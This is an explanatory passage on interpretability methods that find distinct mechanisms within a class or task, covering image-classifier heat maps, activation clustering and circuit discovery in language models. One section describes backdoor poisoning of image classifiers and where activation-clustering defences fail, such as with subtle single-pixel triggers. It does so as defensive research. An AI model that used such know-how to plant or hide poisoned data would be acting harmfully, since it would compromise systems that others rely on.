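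About a fifth of the horse photographs carry this tag, which names the website they came from. When the researchers edited the tag out of a photograph, the classifier no longer recognized the horse, and when they added it to a picture of a sports car, the classifier labeled the car a horse. These edits show that the classifier uses the tag, which the groups alone could not establish. A test score would not have revealed the problem, because the classifier's average precision on horses, a measure of how well it ranks horse pictures above others, was 80.5%, close to the 81.6% of a neural network that relied mostly on the horses themselves.

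The neural network had a different fault. For "aeroplane", a small group of its heat maps showed high relevance along the top and bottom edges. The network takes square pictures, so the researchers had filled the empty space with copies of the border pixels, which for aeroplanes are usually plain sky. Replacing this padding with random noise lowered the aeroplane score sharply, while a sky-blue border lowered it much less. A plain border of a suitable colour raised the aeroplane score on pictures of other things. The researchers had missed this fault when they inspected heat maps by hand.

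The number of groups also needn't equal the number of mechanisms. Two of the four horse groups rely on the same tag and differ mainly in its position. Similarly, a goldfish on the left and a goldfish on the right would have different heat maps even if the same neurons responded to both. Finding the neurons that cause the aeroplane fault would take another step, such as ranking neurons by s between the padding group and the other aeroplanes.

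### Typical and unusual members of a class

Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, use LRP to score the neurons of a hidden layer instead of the pixels. Each training picture in a class gets a list ν with one relevance per neuron. The researchers then fit a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the lists as a combination of several bell-shaped clouds:

p(ν) = Σᵢ λᵢ N(ν; μᵢ, Σᵢ).

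N is the density of a normal distribution, μᵢ is the centre of cloud i, Σᵢ is its covariance, and λᵢ is its share of the pictures. Each cloud stands for one typical way of recognizing the class, which the researchers call a prototype. K-means only finds centres, while a mixture model also estimates the shape and spread of each cloud.

For a new picture, p(ν) measures how typical its relevances are of the class. A single bell curve can be misleading if the class has subsets. In the three-neuron example, it would be centred on the average contributions, (5, 2, 2), so a picture with these values would count as the most typical goldfish, although no picture in the class has them. If B and C vary around their values with a standard deviation of 1, a mixture of two clouds makes (5, 2, 2) about 27 times less likely than the centre of either cloud.

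The difference ν − μᵢ shows which neurons make a picture unusual. In one example, the nearest prototype consists of flamingos standing in water. In the picture, a neuron for water has more relevance than usual and a neuron for red has less. This difference already ranks neurons, but it compares one picture with a prototype. Subtracting one prototype from another would show which neurons separate two subsets.

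However, the network doesn't necessarily recognize a typical picture for a good reason. For the class "carton", the most characteristic feature of the prototype was a grey Chinese watermark. The unusual pictures included a group of cats sitting in cartons, for which the network used cat features as evidence of a carton. A blurred picture from an unrelated collection looked like a typical "Windsor tie", apparently because many training pictures of ties are blurred.

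Dreyer and colleagues also compared relevances with activations. They took sets of eight related animal classes, such as eight kinds of cat, fitted one prototype per class, and assigned new pictures to the most likely prototype. In three networks, they assigned 56%, 67% and 71% of pictures correctly using relevances, compared with 25%, 42% and 36% using average activations. Guessing would give 12.5%. These results may overstate how much relevances help with subsets of one class, because relevances for different classes explain different logits, which have different weights, whereas all the goldfish relevances explain the goldfish logit.

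### Poisoned data under a correct-looking label

Security researchers also test their methods on subsets they planted themselves, as Vu and colleagues did with the ten digits. In a backdoor attack, someone adds training pictures with a small trigger and a false label, so that the network later gives that label to any picture with the trigger. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018), Chen, Carvalho and colleagues reason that the network gives the poisoned and genuine pictures the same label by different mechanisms, so their activations should differ.

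The method records the last hidden layer's activations for all the training data and separates them by label. It reduces each input's activations to ten numbers with independent component analysis, then uses K-means to split each label's inputs into two clusters. In one experiment, 10% of the pictures labelled as each handwritten digit were poisoned: they showed the previous digit, with a pattern of inverted pixels in the corner. The clusters separated poisoned from genuine pictures with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clusters of the raw pixels, so the network must have made the difference much clearer than it was in the pixels.

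K-means returns two clusters for a clean class too, so the method still has to decide whether the clusters mean anything. One guide is the silhouette score. For each picture, let a be its average distance to its own cluster and b its average distance to the other one. The score is

(b − a) / max(a, b),

averaged over all the pictures. It is close to 1 for tight clusters far apart and close to 0 for clusters that run into each other.

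| Class | Score with poisoned data | Score when clean |
|---|---|---|
| Digit 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Digit 2 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Digits 7, 8 and 9 under one label | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Warning signs | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Negative film reviews | 0.30 | 0.07 |

The scores for poisoned and clean classes overlap. The third row is the most relevant to natural subsets, because the researchers merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and so knew it contained three subsets. Yet without poison, this class scored 0.11, the same as the digit 1. When they poisoned it with the digits 4, 5 and 6, the clusters separated the poison with 99.9% accuracy instead of separating the three genuine digits. A strong division can therefore hide weaker ones when K is 2. Chen and colleagues suspect that the network never had to learn the differences between 7, 8 and 9, whereas Yang and colleagues found that merged CIFAR-10 classes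 stayed visibly separate.

The score was even less reliable in later tests. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that scores for clean sets and sets with triggers overlapped, and that many clean sets scored among the highest. The survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that activations separate poisoned data poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single changed pixel.

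Chen and colleagues got better results by removing a cluster, training a new network without it, and having that network classify the removed data. The new network gave the original label to at most 5% of the data in each poisoned cluster, and to between 57% and 100% of the data in each cluster from a clean class. The test shows whether a network can learn to recognize the cluster from the rest of the class, but not how the first network processed the cluster, because it uses a different network.

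The method also doesn't identify which neurons respond to the trigger. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier defence that removes neurons that are inactive on clean data, since some of them may respond only to the trigger. But this defence needs a set of data known to be clean, and it lowers the network's accuracy.

### Sequences of clusters across layers

A division within a class may be visible in one layer but not in another. Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Cluster Paths*, therefore run K-means separately in several layers and describe each picture by its cluster number in each layer, in order. A picture in cluster 2 of the first layer, cluster 5 of the second and cluster 1 of the third has the path 2→5→1. When pictures have the same label but different paths, the network may be classifying them by different mechanisms.

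To test this, they trained a small network to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 and planted a shortcut by putting a red patch on 90% of the training cats and a blue patch on 90% of the training dogs. The network was right on 96.5% of test pictures with the same pattern, but only on 54% when the patch colours were random. This drop shows that it relied mainly on the patches. The researchers then clustered four layers, with two clusters in each of the first three layers and three clusters in the last. Three of the 24 possible paths through these clusters covered almost all of the 10,000 pictures.

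| Path | Cats | Dogs | Patch colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0→1→1→1 | 52 | 4,526 | 4,576 blue, 2 red |
| 1→0→0→0 | 4,531 | 41 | 4,567 red, 4 other |
| 1→0→0→2 | 416 | 431 | mixed |

The exceptions in the table show that the paths follow colour rather than animal. Almost all of the 52 cats on the first path have blue patches, and almost all of the 41 dogs on the second have red ones. The third path is the same as the second until the last layer, so at this level of detail the network processes other colours much like red and separates them only at the end.

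This is a favourable test because the researchers knew what they had planted and chose three clusters in the last layer after trying several numbers. The method also treats the layer as a whole and doesn't identify individual neurons. One could find them by taking two paths that differ in a single layer and ranking that layer's neurons by s between the two paths.

Kroeger and Bindschaedler compare such pairs in a network that predicts hair colour from photographs of celebrities. Two common paths for "blond" differ only in the first layer the researchers clustered. One consists mainly of women with darker blond hair against warm backgrounds, and the other of platinum-blond people against black or white backgrounds. The first path also includes several people with brown hair whom the network labels blond. The researchers think the background may be misleading the network. Changing the backgrounds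 would test this, since an early layer might separate warm-coloured pictures from cold-coloured ones regardless of the label.

### Dividing a class by its errors

All these groups come from inside the network. Another way to divide a class, which needs no clustering, is to separate the pictures the network labels correctly from those it gets wrong. Barlow, a tool Singla and colleagues introduced in 2021, fits a decision tree to neuron activations to find where the errors in a class are concentrated. A decision tree sorts inputs by a series of yes/no questions, such as whether a neuron's activation is above 3, and at each step uses the question that most reduces the uncertainty about the outcome.

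Suppose a network labels 1,000 pictures "goldfish" and 200 of them show something else. The tree tries many thresholds on every neuron and finds the following split:

| Pictures | Number | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| Neuron above 3 | 250 | 140 | 56% |
| Neuron at 3 or below | 750 | 60 | 8% |

Splitting the pictures on the neuron reduces the entropy of "right or wrong" from 0.72 bits to an average of 0.55, a gain of 0.17 bits. One part contains a quarter of the pictures and 70% of the errors. The tree can split each part again on another neuron, and a short list of neurons and thresholds defines each final group.

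This approach finds the group and the neurons together, and it compares the neurons with the network's errors, which are defined independently of them. But a tree that tries thousands of neurons will find some that fit the errors by chance, so the error rates need checking on new pictures. The tree will also miss divisions that don't affect accuracy. If the network recognizes single fish and shoals equally well, separating them won't help the tree predict errors.

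A difference in accuracy doesn't identify its cause. Lapuschkin and colleagues studied two models that both recognized horses more reliably in pictures with hurdles. The Fisher vector classifier used the hurdles, but the neural network's heat maps highlighted the horses and the riders' knees. The horses in these pictures were in mid-jump and facing the camera, which probably made them easy to recognize. A neuron that responds to hurdles could therefore predict the network's successes without contributing to them.

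### The number of groups

How many groups a method finds often depends on a setting. The eigengap helps if the groups are far apart. Lapuschkin and colleagues show this with artificial data from four bell curves whose centres are 2 apart. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the first four eigenvalues are exactly zero. At 0.4, there is still a clear gap after the fourth. At 0.8, the curves overlap so much that the gap disappears, although the data still come from four sources.

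Other criteria for choosing the number of clusters also have problems. Chen and colleagues tried to decide between one cluster and two with the gap statistic, which compares a clustering with what random data would give, but it was largely unsuccessful. Kroeger and Bindschaedler choose the smallest number of clusters that predicts the network's labels well. In their hair-colour network, which has five classes, a second model reproduced 81% of the labels from the full paths when the last layer had 5 clusters, 88% with 10 and about 90% with 15. More clusters brought little improvement. This criterion is sensible for summarizing a whole network, but it can't choose the number of groups inside one predicted class, because all the pictures there have the same label and a single cluster already predicts it perfectly.

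The number of prototypes also affects which pictures seem unusual. The cats in cartons were outliers when Dreyer and colleagues used few prototypes, but got their own prototype when there were more. Adding prototypes also made the results less stable when they repeated the fit on different parts of the data. One reason is that each cloud has fewer pictures. ImageNet has about 1,200 training pictures per class, so five equal clouds would have about 240 each. In a layer with 512 neurons, 240 pictures are too few to determine a full covariance matrix, so the program has to make further assumptions to fit one.

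K-means also puts each picture in only one cluster, although a dark photograph of a shoal could belong with both the dark pictures and the shoals. The sparse autoencoder that Melander and colleagues trained on contributions in ResNet-50 describes each picture by several patterns, so brightness and the number of fish could be separate patterns. The user still has to choose how many patterns the autoencoder can learn.

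### Layers, distances and small subsets

The best layer for grouping inputs depends on the purpose. Chen and colleagues detected poisoned digits more reliably with the last hidden layer alone than with earlier layers included. Finding where a division arises requires comparing several layers, as Alsallakh and colleagues did for mushrooms.

The same activations can produce different groups under different distance measures. For example, a single fish might have activations of (5, 4, 0), another single fish (10, 8, 0) and a shoal (5, 0, 4). Correlation depends on the pattern of the activations and not their size, so the two single fish count as identical. With straight-line distance, which K-means uses, the first single fish is 6.4 from the second but only 5.7 from the shoal. Correlation is the better choice here, but it would hide a division that depends only on how strongly the neurons respond.

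K-means can also fail to separate a small subset that is far from the rest. Suppose 980 goldfish photographs give a neuron values around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and 20 drawings give it a value of 4. K-means searches for the split that most reduces the sum of squared distances to the cluster centres. Cutting the class near 0 reduces this sum by about 740, compared with about 314 for isolating the drawings, so K-means would divide the photographs in half and put the drawings with one of the halves. The poisoned subsets that Chen and colleagues detected were larger, at 10% or more of the class.

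Small changes to a picture can also move it to another cluster. In the hair-colour network, shifting pictures by up to 5% of their width and height changed 19% of the cluster assignments, while accuracy on these pictures fell only from 100% to 91%. Since so many pictures changed cluster, the boundaries between clusters may not separate distinct mechanisms.

### Testing neurons on groups made from those neurons

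Comparing neuron 322 between clusters was partly circular, because neurons used to form clusters tend to differ between those clusters anyway. Random data show how large this effect can be.

Take one neuron whose values over a class are pure noise, following a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. K-means with two clusters cuts the class at 0. The upper half then has a mean of 0.798 and a standard deviation of 0.603, and the lower half is its mirror image. The score is

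s = (0.798 + 0.798) / (0.603 + 0.603) ≈ 1.32.

By the earlier rule for bell curves, a neuron with this score would sort about 91% of pictures correctly. This neuron sorts all of them correctly, even though the class has no subsets, because the clusters are just the pictures where its value is above 0 and those where it is below 0. The table gives the results for other cases, assuming a large number of pictures.

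| Values of the tested neuron | Neurons used for clustering | s |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | The neuron itself | 1.32 |
| Spread evenly over a range | The neuron itself | 1.73 |
| Bell curve | Ten independent noise neurons, including this one, with equal influence | 0.26 |
| Bell curve | Other, independent neurons | 0 |
| Bell curve | Another neuron that has a correlation of 0.8 with it | 0.83 |
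| Two real subsets, 4 apart, each with a standard deviation of 1 | The neuron itself | 2.09 |

The effect is weaker when the clusters depend on many neurons, but an ordinary significance test would still be misleading. With ten noise neurons and 500 pictures, the difference between the cluster averages is about 0.5 for each neuron, almost six times its standard error, so all ten would appear to divide the class.

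Testing on new pictures doesn't solve this problem. If a researcher keeps the cluster centres fixed and assigns each new picture to the nearest one, the same neurons still determine the groups, so the noise neuron in the first row would again score about 1.32. Testing on new pictures guards against a lucky choice of neuron or cluster, but the difference here comes from how the groups are defined.

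A better check is to leave out the neuron under test and cluster the inputs using the others. In the three-neuron example, A and C separate single fish from shoals without B, and B then differs between the groups. Independent noise neurons score 0. But the fifth row shows that passing this check doesn't prove the class has separate subsets. Two neurons that both respond to brightness will pass even if brightness varies smoothly from picture to picture.

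The researcher can also create artificial activations with the same averages and correlations but no subsets, cluster them in the same way, and compare the scores. In the simplest case, a real neuron's score would then have to exceed 1.32 instead of 0. This threshold still depends on how the artificial values are distributed, and evenly spread values raise it to 1.73.

Grouping the inputs using information from outside the network avoids the circularity. For example, Chen and colleagues knew which pictures they had poisoned, and Kroeger and Bindschaedler knew the colour of every patch.

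Changing a neuron's activation cannot replace such information. If the noise neuron has a weight of 1 into the logit, replacing its average in one cluster with its average in the other changes the logit by 1.6. This shows that the neuron affects the logit, but the two groups still come from splitting a single bell curve at an arbitrary point.

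## Different mechanisms within one task in language models

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and the right token changes from prompt to prompt. Researchers therefore study a task instead of a class, where a task is a set of prompts that call for the same kind of answer. One of the most studied tasks is indirect object identification, in which the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers average the scores of the model's parts over many such prompts. As with goldfish pictures, the average can hide whether the model finds the answer the same way each time.

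### Neurons, heads, edges and features

The models in this section are transformers, whose layers contain attention heads and MLP blocks. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. MLP blocks process each position separately and contain neurons in the usual sense. Heads and blocks add their outputs to a shared hidden state, which later components take as input. An edge is the connection from one component's output to a later component's input, and a circuit is usually a set of edges.

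Researchers also use sparse autoencoders to split the hidden state into features, partly because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. However, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that circuits of MLP neurons can be about as sparse as circuits of these features. On a grammar task, about a hundred neurons were enough to control the model's output. Ranking individual neurons is therefore still reasonable in language models, although most of the evidence on different mechanisms within a task comes from studies of edges.

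### Averaged attribution and mixed circuits

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe the usual way of finding a circuit:

1. Compute an attribution s(e; x) for every edge e on every prompt x.
2. Average it over the n prompts: s̄(e) = (1/n) Σ s(e; xᵢ).
3. Keep the edges with the highest averages, such as the top 5%.
4. Replace the values on all other edges with values from a counterfactual prompt, and measure how much of the model's behaviour remains.

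A counterfactual prompt is a copy of the original with the crucial clue changed. In the example, a random name replaces the second "John", so the sentence no longer shows who receives the drink. The measure in the last step is faithfulness:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)),

where m is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a wrong one, C is the circuit, G is the full model and ∅ is the model with every edge replaced. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model. Scores can also exceed 1 or fall below 0.

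In the three-neuron example, the contributions of A, B and C average 5, 2 and 2 over single fish and shoals. With removed neurons set to zero, a circuit containing all three has a faithfulness of 1 on both kinds of picture. A circuit found on single fish alone would contain only A and B, and would score 1 on single fish but 5/9, or 0.56, on shoals. So a perfect score on the mixture doesn't show that every picture uses the same neurons. Averaging can also hide a rare mechanism. An edge that adds 4 to the logit on 5% of prompts and nothing on the rest averages 0.2, so it ranks below an edge that adds 0.3 on every prompt.

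Rai and colleagues tested this by mixing two tasks. In one experiment, half the prompts were sums such as "10 + 50 =". The other half tested entity binding, in which the model reads a list of objects in labelled boxes and must name the contents of one box. The table gives the faithfulness of three circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each containing 5% of the model's roughly one million edges.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
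|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit is nearly useless on the other task, but the mixed circuit does well on both. Of its edges, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. This overlap shows, as faithfulness alone could not, that the mixed circuit is mostly a combination of the other two rather than a new mechanism that serves both tasks.

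The result held for all ten combinations of model and task pair that the researchers tested with this attribution method, which uses integrated gradients. No mixed circuit scored below 0.46 on either of its tasks. With a cruder method based on ordinary gradients, the result held in seven of nine cases. In one of the exceptions, arithmetic and entity binding on Llama, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on arithmetic but only 0.08 on entity binding, so mixing doesn't always go unnoticed.

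### Transfer between variants of one task

To look for different mechanisms within one task, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks: arithmetic, entity binding, the name task, and sequence completion, where the model continues a repeated list of words. Some variants of the name task had three people instead of two, or "Person X" and "Person Y" instead of names. In some variants of entity binding, the question was about the first of eight boxes, and in others it was about the last.

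For each variant, the researchers found a circuit on 600 prompts and tested it on 200 new ones. They then tested the circuit from variant i on the prompts of variant j and computed the shortfall

Δ = f(Cⱼ on j) − f(Cᵢ on j),

which compares it with the circuit found on variant j itself. They counted a transfer as a failure if the shortfall was larger than chance variation in the test prompts would explain. To estimate that variation, they twice drew a random sample from a variant's 200 test prompts, with repeats allowed, and noted how far apart the same circuit's two scores were. They did this 2,000 times and took the value that 95% of the differences stayed below. The median over the variants was 0.056.

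| Task | Both directions transfer | One direction transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total of 136 pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

One-way transfer is hard to interpret. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for the first of eight boxes scores only 0.27 on questions about the last box, while the last box's own circuit scores 0.93. But the last box's circuit works well on questions about the first. The mechanism for the last box may include the one for the first, or the two may partly overlap.

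A one-way result can also mean that the search found a poor circuit. In the same model, the circuit from box lists separated by full stops scores 0.45 on its own prompts and 0.53 on lists separated by commas. The circuit from the comma lists scores 1.07 and 1.10. This is a one-way transfer by the researchers' rule, but the full-stop circuit is weak on both kinds of list, so there is little reason to think the model handles the two kinds of punctuation differently.

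The seven pairs that fail in both directions are better evidence, but they vary in strength. Four come from the name task, and three of those pair names with letters, one in each of the three models. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for names scores 0.56 on letters, compared with 0.83 for the letters' own circuit. The circuit for letters scores 0.60 on names, compared with 0.73 for the names' own circuit. The weakest of the seven is a pair of box positions in Qwen. The circuit for the eighth box scores 0.92 on questions about the fourth, compared with 0.98 for the fourth box's own circuit. That shortfall is just above the threshold of 0.053, but the transferred circuit reproduces nearly all of the behaviour.

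The edges are less informative than the scores. Rai and colleagues measured edge overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them. Circuits from two halves of the same variant had an overlap of 0.58. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transfer both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transfer one way and 0.45 for pairs that transfer neither way. Overlap therefore can't distinguish two-way pairs from one-way pairs.

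### Grouping prompts by their attributions

If a dataset mixes mechanisms, one remedy is to separate the prompts before averaging. Rai and colleagues do this with the per-prompt attributions that the usual procedure averages away:

1. Compute the attribution of every edge on each prompt.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that together hold 99% of the total attribution, ignoring signs. Marked edges become 1 and the rest 0.
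3. Reduce each list of zeros and ones to 20 numbers with principal component analysis.
4. Sort the prompts into K groups with K-means.
5. Find a circuit for each group in the usual way.
6. Test every circuit on every held-out prompt, and compare the pattern with circuits from random groups of the same sizes.

Step 2 discards the size of each attribution and records only which edges matter. This would still separate single fish (1, 1, 0) from shoals (1, 0, 1) in the three-neuron example, but it would not separate prompts that use the same edges to different degrees. However, the researchers report similar results without this step.

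The method separated mixtures of different tasks well, and in all three models every group contained prompts from a single task. In GPT-2, the name and sequence-completion prompts formed seven groups. The circuits from the sequence groups scored near zero on almost all name prompts, and the name circuits scored poorly on sequence prompts. Random groups showed no such division, because each contained both tasks.

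Results within a task were more mixed. For the seven pairs without transfer in either direction, the groups largely matched the variants. But only four of these pairs had circuits that clearly covered different variants, and a fifth had a weaker pattern. Random groups produced a visible boundary in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, the groups were not consistently better than random ones at separating prompts that need different circuits.

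The researchers also had to set the number of groups, K, by hand. They used the gap statistic to choose K for the mixtures of tasks, but for mixtures of only two or three variants it typically returned ten groups. They therefore set K to the number of variants, which someone with an ordinary dataset would not know. Clustering pictures raises the same difficulty.

Even a perfect match between groups and variants doesn't show that the model uses a different mechanism for each variant. In Llama, the method separated sums in digits from sums in words without error. Yet the circuit found on digit sums scored 1.00 on word sums, and the circuit found on word sums scored 0.90 on digit sums. The attributions probably differ because the model reads different text, while much of the computation that matters for the answer is the same. Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses, which seems right.

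### A separate circuit for each prompt

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, avoid averaging altogether by tracing a circuit for one prompt at a time. Their method, ACC++, explains why each attention head attends to a particular word. Before normalisation, the head's attention from position d to position s is

score = x_dᵀ Ω x_s,

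where x_d and x_s are the hidden states at the two positions and Ω is a matrix built from the head's weights. Singular value decomposition splits Ω into separate channels:

Ω = Σₖ σₖ uₖ vₖᵀ.

A signal is what one earlier component writes into one of these channels. The program ranks the signals by integrated gradients and removes the highest-ranked ones until the head's attention to that word falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges of the circuit, and the program repeats the procedure for the attention heads that sent them. The first components it traces are those that directly affect the logit of the answer. For the name task in GPT-2, the circuit for a prompt has on average 85 components and 154 edges.

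These circuits fall into clear clusters, which follow the order of the two names in GPT-2 and smaller changes in wording in Pythia-160M. The same head can appear in several clusters but receive different signals in each. When Franco and colleagues translated the task into other languages, the models also reused components, but the signals between them were often language-specific.

Rai and colleagues report scores that agree with the result for GPT-2. On sentences that mention the answer second, the circuit found from those sentences scored 0.85, while the circuit found from sentences that mention it first scored 0.52. On sentences that mention the answer first, the circuit found from those sentences scored 0.59 and the other circuit scored 0.55. So name order affects which edges the search finds in GPT-2, and at least one of the resulting circuits works poorly in place of the other.

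### Different circuits for the same computation

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue that circuits can look different even when the model computes its answers the same way. They object that Franco and colleagues did not test whether circuits from one cluster work on prompts from another.

This can happen in the backup network, where either neuron alone can produce the full output. A search that removes unnecessary neurons one at a time would remove whichever it tests first and then have to keep the other. Two runs could therefore return perfectly faithful circuits with no neuron in common, and the difference would come from the search rather than the inputs.

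To test this on real models, the researchers chose a task with a fixed rule. The prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and the first five again, and the model should continue with the target. They varied only how common the words are in the model's training data. Four conditions each drew words from a different frequency band, with word length matched between bands, and a fifth drew words according to their natural frequency. They generated three sets of prompts for each condition and found a circuit for each set in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

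Their search method, ACDC, replaces one edge's value at a time with the value from a corrupted prompt and drops the edge if the model's output probabilities barely change. The resulting circuits differed by frequency. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 between circuits from the same frequency band and 0.366 between circuits from different bands, a small but statistically reliable difference. Even within one band, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits.

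Despite these differences, the circuits were mostly interchangeable. In the largest model, they predicted the right word 88% of the time on their own band and 86% on the others. The average advantage on a circuit's own band was at most about 3 percentage points across the five models. In the four larger models, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered almost all of a full circuit's accuracy.

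Bayat Makou and colleagues give most weight to a further test. They start from the edges common to all five conditions, add the edges specific to one band, and compare the gains in accuracy:

transfer efficiency = (average gain on the other bands) / (gain on the band itself).

The result was between 81% and 97%, so edges that seem specific to rare words help almost as much with common ones. But in every model, the gain on the band itself equals the gap between the common core and the full circuit. The paper also reports that edges unique to one band add almost nothing. The added edges therefore seem to include many shared by several bands, which would naturally help on more than one band. The scores of the complete circuits are simpler evidence for the same conclusion.

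The researchers also swapped hidden states between prompts, both within the same band and across different bands. In models with at least 160 million parameters, the output followed the prompt that supplied the hidden state at least 94% of the time in both cases. The swaps worked best in late layers, such as layer 21 of 24. By then the hidden state may already contain the answer, in which case the swap would work even if the model had reached the answer differently for each prompt. The result shows that the model represents the answer in a compatible form across bands, but it is weaker evidence about how the model reached that answer.

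### A task with two planted routes

Bayat Makou and colleagues built a task that requires two mechanisms, because a failure to find different mechanisms means little if the test couldn't have detected them. The first token of each prompt is one of two cues. After one cue, the model must find an earlier occurrence of a word and copy the word that follows it. After the other, it must ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a fixed table that it memorised in training.

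They trained ten small transformers, and seven learned both rules. Before looking for circuits, they tested whether the rules used different components. In six models, removing the attention heads in three of the four layers harmed copying but not the memorised answers, and removing the MLP blocks in those layers did the reverse.

The same analysis gave a very different result on these six models. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.789, while circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.211, not far above the 0.141 expected from their size alone. A circuit worked almost perfectly on new prompts for its own rule, but on the other rule it chose correctly between the two possible answers only 58% of the time, close to guessing. The average transfer efficiency was −0.056, so adding the edges for one rule gave no benefit on the other.

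This is a useful control, and Vu and colleagues used a similar idea when they grouped ten digits under two labels. The control shows that the test can detect two mechanisms that use almost entirely separate components, but not that it can detect two that share most of their components, which may be more common in large models.

### Comparing the two tests

Both groups of researchers accept that different edges alone don't prove different mechanisms, and both test whether circuits work on prompts other than those used to find them. They reach different conclusions partly because they varied different things.

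| | Rai and colleagues | Bayat Makou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between prompts | Wording, number of items, position of the answer, names or letters | How common the words are |
| Search | Rank edges by average attribution and keep the top 5% | Remove edges one at a time |
| Score | Logit difference compared with the full model | Share of correct predictions |
| Allowance for chance | Resampled test prompts | Three separate searches per condition |
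| Control with known mechanisms | Mixtures of different tasks | Small models with two planted routes |

A model can copy a rare word by the same rule as a common one, so there was little reason to expect two mechanisms in the copying task. Asking about the eighth box instead of the first, or about letters instead of names, changes more of what the model has to do. Both results can therefore be correct. (In a smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement, Bayat Makou and colleagues again varied word frequency, and the circuits again transferred well.)

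The copying experiment weakens the case for counting one-way transfers as different mechanisms. In the largest Pythia model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the more common bands, while circuits from the more common bands scored 71.7% on the rarer ones. Many of these pairs would probably count as one-way under Rai and colleagues' rule. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to circuit size, because the search kept more edges for rare words. Rai and colleagues compare circuits of equal size, so size can't explain their 86 one-way pairs, but differences in circuit quality might.

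The allowance for chance is also incomplete, because it covers the choice of test prompts but not the choice of prompts used to find the circuit. A second search on new prompts from the same variant might find a circuit that scores several points lower, and some of the smaller failures to transfer might then disappear.

The result for names and letters is the hardest to dismiss. Circuits transfer poorly between the two in both directions in three models, and in GPT-2 the same happens with a second search method, which replaces edges directly instead of using gradients. With that method, the circuit for names scored 0.62 on letters, compared with 0.90 for the letter circuit, and the circuit for letters scored 0.65 on names, compared with 0.94 for the name circuit. Each circuit still reproduces more than half of the behaviour on the other's prompts. Most likely, the model shares some steps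 between names and letters and has separate components for others, so it may be wrong to describe this as either one mechanism or two.

Successful transfer can also be misleading, because a circuit made of edges doesn't specify what information the edges carry. Franco and colleagues found that the same head can receive different signals on different prompts. The Pythia circuits also don't specify positions, so if rare and common words use the same edge at different places in the text, the circuit doesn't show the difference.

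The result also depends on what the researchers remove. Many earlier studies kept all the outputs of any component with at least one edge in the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised the accuracy of the common core by 0.22 to 0.85 compared with keeping only the core's edges, so it could make almost any two circuits look interchangeable.

### Features that separate failures from successes

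Researchers can also divide a task by whether the model answers correctly, as Barlow divides an image class by its errors. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) tried this on GPT-2 small in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*. They generated 300 prompts for the name task, varying the people, the place, the wording and the object given. The model named the right person for 239 of them (79.7%).

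On each prompt, the researchers recorded the hidden state entering layer 8 and used a sparse autoencoder to convert it into 24,576 features. They averaged each feature over the last three tokens and compared the failures with the successes using Cohen's d:

d = (μ_fail − μ_success) / σ,

where σ is the pooled standard deviation of the two groups. This resembles the score s for subsets of a class, except that s divides by the sum of the two standard deviations. If they are equal, s is half of d.

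After a strict correction for testing so many features, 146 differed significantly between failures and successes. Feature 17,491 differed most (d = 2.93). It was active on 42 of the 61 failures and 3 of the 239 successes. An automatic labelling system had described it as a feature for cryptographic keys.

The explanation was the word "keys". The object was "the keys" in 45 of the prompts, and the feature was almost inactive on all the others. GPT-2 failed on 42 of those 45 prompts (93.3%) and on 19 of the other 255 (7.5%). The feature's counts exactly match what a detector for the word "keys" would give. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi first suspected that the model was confusing door keys with encryption keys and that this interfered with finding the name. They then ran three checks.

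The first test removed the feature's contribution from the hidden state at every position in the 45 prompts. If the feature had caused the failures, accuracy should have risen, but it fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three correct answers to two. The feature therefore marks the prompts on which the model fails, but removing it doesn't correct the model's answers.

The second check compared the features with the hidden state itself. A simple classifier using the 100 features that differed most predicted failure with an AUC of 0.927, and one using the 768 raw coordinates reached 0.929. The features therefore made the result easier to interpret but did not improve prediction. Much of this accuracy could come from recognising one word, since a perfect detector for "keys" would have an AUC of about 0.84 on these prompts.

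For the third check, they generated the prompts again with five random seeds. The failure rate on "the keys" stayed between 75.0% and 93.3%, so the problem is real. But feature 17,491 ranked first in only one of the five runs. After a single run, a researcher might have worked hard to explain a feature that ranked first by chance.

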